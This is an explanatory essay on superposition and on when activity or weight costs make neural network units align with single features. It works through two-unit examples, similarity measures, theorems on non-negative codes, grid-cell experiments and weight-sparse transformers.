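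Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) repeated the task without the mixture. With squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the others. With errors raised to the fourth power, it spread the error across all 100 features. Higher powers favour spreading the error because they penalise large errors more heavily relative to small ones. For example, an error of 1 on one feature and 0 on another gives a total loss of 1 under either rule, but an error of 0.75 on both gives 1.13 with squares and only 0.63 with fourth powers.

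With a fourth-power loss, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the researchers moved one feature's activity onto the neurons for another, the network output the second feature in every pair they tested. This is much better evidence than the loss alone, because it shows that the groups of neurons determine the output. It is also a clear example of rare features that have no axis of their own. But the result comes from a one-layer network with known features, and it depended on the choice of loss.

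### Comparing superposed networks

Researchers often ask whether two networks, or a network and a brain, represent the same things. The most direct method is to match their units one by one. This fails when one representation is a rotation of the other, so many researchers use measures that rotation doesn't affect, such as representational similarity analysis. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that superposition can make these measures misleading too.

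They compare networks that have exactly the same features but store them in different directions. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and there are many inputs, the similarity score is approximately

Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Bᵢⱼ²)

where A and B are the two networks' tables of overlaps, WᵀW. The formula covers both representational similarity analysis and the linear version of another common measure, centred kernel alignment.

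Rotating a pentagon leaves its overlaps unchanged, so the rotated copy scores 1. Now suppose the second network puts the same five features around the pentagon in the order 1, 3, 5, 2, 4. Every pair of neighbours in the first network is then a pair of non-neighbours in the second, and vice versa. The five diagonal entries contribute 5 to the numerator, and the other 20 contribute 0.309 × (−0.809) = −0.25 each, or −5 in total. The score is therefore 0, although both networks store the same five features in a pentagon.

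Larger networks with random directions also score low. For two networks with m units each and the same n features, the expected score is about m/(m + n + 1) if the weights come from a normal distribution. If the networks share only some of their features, the same calculation multiplies the score by the fraction they share:

| Features in each network | Features in common | Units in each network | Expected score |
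|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.33 |

The networks in the second row score higher than those in the first, although they share only half their features. Liu and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in simulations. The low score doesn't mean the smaller networks have lost the features. By the paper's criterion, about 46 units are enough to recover 1,000 features if no more than ten are present at a time.

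Predicting one network's units from all the units of the other has the same problem. A low score on this test also rules out a good one-to-one match, because the best prediction from all the units is at least as accurate as the best prediction from any single unit.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the features instead. When they trained SAEs with access to the true features, the similarity score rose to nearly 1 as long as the layer had enough units to recover those features. SAEs trained only on the activity recovered much, but not all, of the lost similarity.

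They also compared pairs of image models from the DINO and CLIP families. In most cases, one model's SAE latents predicted the other model's activity better than the first model's raw activity did. They interpret this as consistent with superposition in real networks. However, there were twice as many latents as units, and the researchers had trained the SAEs to reconstruct both models from either one, so the latents might have predicted better even without superposition.

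In practice, the size of the effect depends on how differently two networks arrange their features. The low scores in the table apply when the arrangements are independent. Networks with similar designs and training data may arrange their features similarly. Liu and colleagues note that some tuning in the visual system, such as that of face-selective cells, is much the same across individuals and species.

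## When a cost on activity brings the three properties together

If a layer is penalized for its activity, giving each rare feature its own unit can minimize the penalty. The layer then has sparse activity, sparse features and axis-aligned features at once. If the features are common, mixing them across units can give a lower penalty. Two features and two units are enough to work out how common the features must be for this to happen.

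### Two features, two units and an L1 penalty

The two features are independent. Each is +1 with probability p/2, −1 with probability p/2, and 0 otherwise. The cost is the L1 penalty, |h₁| + |h₂|, which is the layer's total absolute activity.

In the aligned code, h₁ = x₁ and h₂ = x₂. Each unit contributes p on average, so the expected cost is 2p. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives

h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

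h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2

The costs for each kind of input are:

| Features present | Probability | Cost when aligned | Cost when rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2p(1 − p) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Both | p² | 2 | 1.41 |

As in the earlier rotation of French and chess, a single feature puts both units at 0.71 in size, and two features leave only one unit active, at 1.41. The rotated code therefore costs √2, or about 1.41, whenever at least one feature is present. The probability of that is 1 − (1 − p)² = p(2 − p), so the expected cost is

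√2 · p(2 − p)

The aligned code is cheaper when 2p < √2 · p(2 − p), which simplifies to

p < 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59

| p | Aligned | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| 0.8 | 1.60 | 1.36 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

At p = 0.1, the code with the lower activity penalty has all three properties. Each feature is present on 10% of inputs, has its own unit, and makes that unit active on 10% of inputs. At p = 0.8, the features are dense and the lower-penalty code mixes them.

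Angles in between are never the cheapest. For a rotation by θ, up to 45 degrees, the expected cost is

2p(cos θ + (1 − p) sin θ)

For any p below 1, this rises at first as θ increases from zero. At p = 0.8, it rises from 1.60 to 1.63 at about 11 degrees, then falls to 1.36 at 45 degrees. A layer that starts out aligned could therefore stay aligned even when the rotated code has a lower cost, because training changes the weights in small steps and the first steps toward it would increase the cost.

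### The form of the cost

If the cost sums squares instead of absolute values, it no longer favors the aligned code. The sum of squares is the squared length of the activity vector, which rotation doesn't change. When one feature is present, the two units in the rotated code contribute 1/2 each, for a total of 1. When both are present, only one unit is active, and it contributes 2. The aligned code has the same totals, so both codes have an expected cost of 2p.

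Other costs give other results:

| Cost | Aligned | Rotated | At p = 0.1 | Cheaper code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of active units | 2p | p(4 − 3p) | 0.20 and 0.37 | Aligned if p < 0.67 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2p | √2 · p(2 − p) | 0.20 and 0.27 | Aligned if p < 0.59 |
| Sum of squares | 2p | 2p | 0.20 and 0.20 | Neither |
| Sum of fourth powers | 2p | p(1 + 3p) | 0.20 and 0.13 | Rotated if p < 0.33 |

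A penalty on the fourth power of activity reverses the preference for rare features because it is much larger for one large value than for two moderate ones. To predict alignment, we therefore need to know how the penalty grows with the size of each unit's response, not just that there is one.

The comparison is fair only because every feature direction has length 1. Otherwise a network could, like an SAE, lower any of the last three costs just by shrinking its activity. Researchers usually prevent this by adding a cost on the weights.

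### Features that occur together

Independence matters only because it determines how often both features are present. Suppose one feature is present on a fraction a of inputs and both are present on a fraction b. The aligned code costs a + 2b and the rotated code costs √2(a + b), so the aligned code is cheaper when

b/(a + b) < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41

In other words, among the inputs that contain either feature, fewer than 41% may contain both.

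The aligned code has the lower activity cost when the features never occur together, and the rotated code has the lower cost when they always occur together with independent signs. Both results hold however rare the features are. In the second case, when the features occur with probability p = 0.1, the cost is 0.14 for the rotated code and 0.20 for the aligned code.

In that last case, the rotated code is aligned with a different list of features, "same sign" and "opposite sign". One unit is active when the two signs agree and the other when they differ, and only one of these features is present at a time. The L1 penalty aligns the units with this sparser list, whether or not the researcher had it in mind.

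### More features than units

If there are more units than features, the aligned code can leave the extra units idle. If there are fewer, some features must share a unit, lie between the axes or go unstored. A direction of length 1 halfway between two axes incurs a penalty of 1.41 each time its feature is present, while a direction along an axis incurs a penalty of only 1, even if another feature already points the opposite way. The penalty therefore favours aligned features but doesn't guarantee monosemantic units. For example, random initial weights can cause features to collide on one neuron.

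A penalty can also make a feature not worth storing. Elhage and colleagues report that an L1 penalty on the hidden activity removes superposition from their toy models by dropping the less important features. A calculation for a single feature shows how this can happen. Suppose a feature of importance I is stored on one unit with weight r, and the network reads it out with the same weight. When the feature is 1, the unit's value is r and the readout is r², so the loss is

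I(1 − r²)² + λr

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Dropping the feature gives a loss of I. If we leave out biases and interference, some value of r does better than this only if λ is below about 1.09 × I. For a direction spread equally over two units, the penalty is 1.41λr and the limit falls to 0.77 × I. With λ = 0.9, a feature of importance 1 is therefore worth storing on an axis but not halfway between two. Its frequency makes no difference, since the error and the penalty both arise only when the feature is present.

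In a pentagon, at most one of the five directions can lie on an axis, so a penalty of this strength outweighs the benefit of representing most of them. The calculation gives less reason to expect antipodal pairs to disappear, because they can lie on the axes without any extra penalty. Either way, the network becomes easier to read partly because it represents fewer features.

### Firing costs in the brain

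Neurons use energy to fire. If the brain's total energy use is a sum over neurons, it can change when the same information is spread over different neurons, so the axes of individual neurons are not interchangeable with other directions. One hypothesis is that this energy use gives the brain a privileged basis. Evolution and learning would keep energy use low, and as a result neurons would come to represent single variables.

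As the table of costs shows, whether features align with neurons depends on the form of the cost. If energy use is proportional to firing rate, rare features should align and very common ones should mix. If it grows with the square of the rate, rotating the features doesn't change the cost. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, assume a squared cost and still derive alignment by also requiring that firing rates can't be negative.

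A neuron can't fire at a rate of −1, so the two-unit layer needs a change before it can describe real neurons. There are two simple ways to do this:

- *Two neurons for each unit.* One neuron fires for positive values and the other for negative values. Their rates add up to the absolute value, so the L1 costs at p = 0.1 are still 0.20 and 0.27.
- *A baseline rate.* Each neuron fires steadily, and the features raise or lower its rate. The aligned code needs a baseline of 1. The rotated code needs 1.41, because (x₁ − x₂)/√2 can be as low as −1.41. The features average zero, so the average activity is just the sum of the baselines, which is 2 for the aligned code and 2.83 for the rotated one.

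With a baseline, alignment has a lower activity cost at every value of p, even when both features are always present, but the activity is no longer sparse. At p = 0.1, an aligned neuron is silent only when its feature is −1, so it is active on 95% of inputs. Pairs of neurons also have a lower activity cost at this frequency, with a total of 0.20 compared with 2 for the baseline.

### Proofs for codes with a baseline

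Whittington and colleagues prove that the baseline argument holds for any number of independent variables, under these conditions:

1. The variables have mean zero, the same variance σ², and values from −a to a.
2. Each neuron's rate is a weighted sum of the variables plus a baseline, and is never negative.
3. The variances of all the neurons add up to a fixed number C, so the layer can't save energy by falling silent.

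A code then has the lowest average squared activity exactly when each neuron depends on at most one variable and every baseline is as low as possible. The energy of such a code is C(1 + a²/σ²).

A cost on squared activity favors aligned neurons because a neuron's average squared activity, or energy, equals its variance plus its baseline squared. Suppose two independent variables are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so each has a variance of 1/3. Aligned neurons need a baseline of 1 to keep their activity from going negative, which gives a total energy of 2 × (1/3 + 1) = 2.67. A 45-degree rotation leaves the variances unchanged but raises each baseline to 1.41, because the two variables sometimes reach their lowest values together. The total energy is then 2 × (1/3 + 2) = 4.67.

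In a second theorem, the layer receives only mixtures of the variables, and a linear readout of the layer must reproduce those mixtures exactly. If the variables contribute to the mixtures along perpendicular vectors of equal length, and the readout weights have a fixed total size, then in the linear codes with the least activity each neuron still encodes at most one variable. The layer can therefore separate the variables without labels.

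The published version of this theorem was wrong, because it didn't require the code to be linear in the variables. Whittington and colleagues have since corrected it and added a counterexample. It uses four neurons for two variables spread evenly between −1 and 1:

ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v), ReLU(−v)

where u and v are (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2. Every neuron is mixed, yet the energy is 2/3, half of the 4/3 that the best linear code needs with readout weights of the same size. This code has two neurons for each direction and so needs no baseline. Its energy is the average of u² + v², which is the same at every angle, so replacing u and v with x₁ and x₂ would be exactly as cheap. Once neurons come in such pairs, a squared cost no longer favours alignment.

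An L1 penalty on these pairs would favour mixing. For variables spread evenly between −1 and 1, the total absolute activity averages 1 for the aligned code and 0.94 after a 45-degree rotation. Such variables are almost never zero, so they behave like the dense features in the two-unit example. Whittington and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a geometric argument. In their simulations, an L1 penalty didn't separate six such variables at any strength they tried, but it did separate six categories, of which only one is present at a time. That also fits the two-unit example, where features that never occur together always incur a smaller L1 penalty on separate units.

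The theorems show that units are monosemantic, which is a property of rows, but not that each variable has only one unit. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a neuron, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weights, have the same energy as the original, since 4 × (1/2)² = 1. The L1 cost would double from 1 to 2, so it would also discourage the copies.

Whittington and colleagues trained networks to see how far the result extends. In networks with one hidden layer, units became selective for single variables only when the researchers combined non-negative activity with costs on both activity and weights. Otherwise, units responded to mixtures of variables. In deeper networks with inputs distorted by cubing, the early layers remained mixed and the later ones separated the variables. For nonlinear codes, the researchers claim no support beyond these simulations,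 and the counterexample shows that any general proof would need further assumptions.

### The range of the variables

The argument doesn't require the variables to be independent. A mixed neuron needs a high baseline only if its variables can reach their extremes together, and how often they do so doesn't matter. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) turn this observation into an exact condition in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*.

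They study linear, non-negative codes that reproduce the variables perfectly with the least squared activity and squared weights. For two variables s₁ and s₂ with mean zero, measured so that neither falls further below zero than it rises above it, the best code is unmixed exactly when

(min(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂))² + 2w₁w₂ · cov(s₁, s₂) > (w₁ min s₁)² + (w₂ min s₂)²

for every choice of weights w₁ and w₂ other than two zeros. The first term is the squared baseline of a mixed neuron, and cov is the covariance, which adds to or subtracts from that neuron's variance. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared baselines of two separate neurons. If even one pair of weights breaks the inequality, the best code contains mixed neurons.

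When the variables are uncorrelated and each ranges from −1 to 1, we can picture the condition by plotting each input as a point with coordinates s₁ and s₂. The best code is unmixed exactly when a rubber band stretched around these points would enclose the circle of radius 1.

- If the points fill the square from −1 to 1, the band encloses the circle and the code is unmixed.
- If they fill only the diamond where |s₁| + |s₂| is at most 1, the band cuts through the circle and the code is mixed. The variables are still uncorrelated and have the same ranges, but they never reach their extremes together.
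- If we cut all four corners off the square gradually, the code stays unmixed until the largest possible value of |s₁| + |s₂| falls to about 1.41.

Correlation alone doesn't cause mixing. Let two variables take only the values −1 and 1 and agree on 99% of inputs. They are far from independent, but all four combinations occur, so the best code gives them separate neurons. (In the picture, correlation stretches the circle into an ellipse, but the ellipse still fits inside the square.)

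Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best code from unmixed to mixed. This sensitivity comes partly from requiring perfect reconstruction. When they allowed small errors, the network ignored very improbable points, so an extreme combination affects the code only if it occurs often enough.

They also tested nonlinear networks that the proof doesn't cover. One network received an image with a single bright pixel and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and where it was within the region. When every combination could occur, the hidden units separated the two variables. Removing combinations at the corners, such as the lowest region with the lowest position, made the units increasingly mixed. Removing the whole diagonal did not mix them, and correlating the variables without removing any combinations had a weaker effect than removing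 the corner combinations. Networks without the costs on activity and weights didn't separate the variables in the first place.

### Grid cells near rewards

The best-known neurons for testing these predictions are in the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation. Its grid cells fire at regularly spaced places that form a hexagonal lattice, while its object-vector cells fire at a particular distance and direction from an object. Whittington and colleagues trained a model to predict an animal's location, nearby objects and next action, and moved the objects between tasks. The model's units split into two groups, one resembling grid cells and the other resembling object-vector cells, but without the ReLU all the units looked alike.

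Two experiments published in 2019 seemed to give conflicting results about how rewards affect grid cells. Butler and colleagues found that rewards rotated the lattice of locations where the cells fire, but the cells still responded only to space. Boccara and colleagues found that the lattice warped towards the rewards, so the cells responded to a mixture of space and reward.

Whittington and colleagues attribute the warping to a dependence between the two variables, because the animals in that experiment ran along fixed routes between the rewards. But Dorrell and colleagues note that location and reward weren't independent in the other experiment either, since some places were much more likely to contain a reward. They argue that the results differ because of the range of combinations of location and reward that could occur. Butler and colleagues alternated sessions with specific reward locations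 and sessions with randomly placed rewards, so every combination could occur. Boccara and colleagues kept the possible reward locations fixed for the day, which ruled out many combinations.

Dorrell and colleagues tested the explanation by training recurrent networks to track their own position and their displacement from a reward. The reward was placed at random in some simulated rooms and in one of two fixed locations in others. Separate units continued to represent position and displacement as the share of rooms with fixed rewards increased. Units became mixed, representing both, only when every room had a fixed reward.

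The theory explains a puzzling disagreement well, but the researchers knew both results before they developed it. The experiments also differed in other ways, including how the animals moved. A stronger test would vary only the share of sessions with random rewards. The theory predicts that the lattice should stay regular until that share is very small. The exact threshold can't be determined from the theory alone, because it depends on how much error the brain tolerates. Dorrell and colleagues agree that their theory still needs experimental validation.

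An incomplete list of variables can hide mixing in a neuron, but it can also make a pure neuron look mixed, so the theory looks wrong when it is right. Suppose an animal tracks three objects whose positions are correlated, and each neuron represents one object. To an experimenter who knows about only two of the objects, neurons for the third will seem to respond to both of them. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced this effect in a trained network.

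They suggest that this may explain some reports of mixed neurons in the entorhinal cortex, but not all of them. Neurons there that respond to both position and velocity seem to be truly mixed, and the brain probably uses them to update its estimate of where the animal is.

### The case for mixed neurons

Brains have to do more than save energy, and mixing variables within a neuron can make information easier to use. Rigotti and colleagues (2013) argued this for the prefrontal cortex, an area involved in planning and decisions, where many neurons respond to several task variables at once.

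Let a and b be two variables that are either 0 or 1, each with its own unit, and suppose a later neuron has to fire when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of the two units with a threshold can do this. If 1 for a alone and 1 for b alone both push the sum over the threshold, having both pushes it further over. Adding one mixed unit solves the problem:

c = ReLU(a + b − 1)

This unit is active only when both variables are 1, so a + b − 2c is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. With all three units, a weighted sum and a threshold can separate the four combinations of a and b in all 16 possible ways. With only the two aligned units, 14 of the 16 are possible. A unit that computes a + b wouldn't help, because the next layer can already compute that sum, so the argument supports only nonlinear mixing.

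A brain with many such units is flexible because it can learn a new rule by adjusting one set of outgoing weights, without first building a new representation. The fruit fly's Kenyon cells are a plausible example. They outnumber their inputs by about ten to one, which should make it easier for the fly to associate a behaviour with any particular smell.

The theorems don't contradict this, because they assume that the rest of the network needs only the variables themselves or linear mixtures of them. If it also needs a signal for whether exactly one of two variables is 1, representing only those variables is no longer enough. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a given brain area has to compute. Whittington and colleagues suggest that mixed neurons may be common when an animal has practised a few kinds of trial so often that it can treat each as a separate category. If the animal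 has to handle new combinations of familiar variables, separate neurons for each variable may work better. They also cite recordings from the frontal and parietal cortex in which different neurons represent different variables or tasks.

Dorrell and colleagues add that finding mixed neurons doesn't show that an animal needs them for complicated rules. If some combinations of two variables never occur, mixing can simply save energy. To decide between these explanations, an experimenter would have to change either the rule or which combinations occur, while keeping the other the same.

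### Limiting the weights

A penalty can also apply to a network's connections. In the two-unit layer, the aligned code needs two non-zero weights and the rotated code needs four. These numbers don't depend on p, so a limit on the number of non-zero weights favours alignment for common features as well as rare ones.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformer language models on Python code under such a limit. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. Because the limit also applies to the matrices that read from and write to the residual stream, it gives even the residual stream a privileged basis.

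The researchers then looked for circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes that kept the error below a fixed level with all other nodes frozen at their average values. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to one coordinate of the residual stream, and an edge is a non-zero weight between two nodes. At the same error, the circuits in a weight-sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

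The circuit for quotation marks has only 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works like this:

1. The first MLP layer writes two signals at the opening quotation mark. One is positive for either kind of mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark.
3. The same head copies the second signal to the end of the string, where it determines which closing mark the model predicts.

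Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far and stores the result in a single residual coordinate, whose size indicates how deeply the list is nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that the full model would choose the wrong ending if the list was long, which dilutes the average, or if an earlier comment contained an unmatched bracket, which raises it. Both changes caused the predicted error. Correctly predicting how the model fails on new inputs is much stronger evidence than a plausible label for a node.

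Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. Reducing the number of non-zero weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider with the same number of non-zero weights improves both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect to train the most capable models this way.

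The evidence differs for each of the three properties:

| Property | Evidence in the weight-sparse models |
|---|---|
| Sparse activity | Moderate, and mostly imposed. A rule keeps one value in four at the places where layers read and write. |
| Sparse features | Not measured. |
| Axis-aligned features | Strong for a few variables in simple circuits, weaker in complex ones. |

Allowing one in four activations to be nonzero is much less sparse than the 2.7% that T5-Base reached without any penalty. But this limit doesn't apply to the residual stream, where kurtosis rose as the weights became sparser. Limiting the weights therefore seems to concentrate activity in fewer coordinates without a direct penalty on activity. Adding some activity sparsity made the circuits smaller for a given ability, but adding too much worsened this trade-off between size and ability.

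The dense and weight-sparse models process the same Python code, so feature sparsity can't explain why their circuits differ in size.

The evidence for alignment comes from variables such as the type of quotation mark and the depth of a list, each of which has its own coordinate at some point in the circuit. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for close study because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Only some of the nodes had a single meaning throughout the training data. In the more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition among small groups of nodes may be useful to the model, or that their models may be too narrow to give every concept its own coordinate, since they have thousands of coordinates while a large SAE has millions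 of latents.
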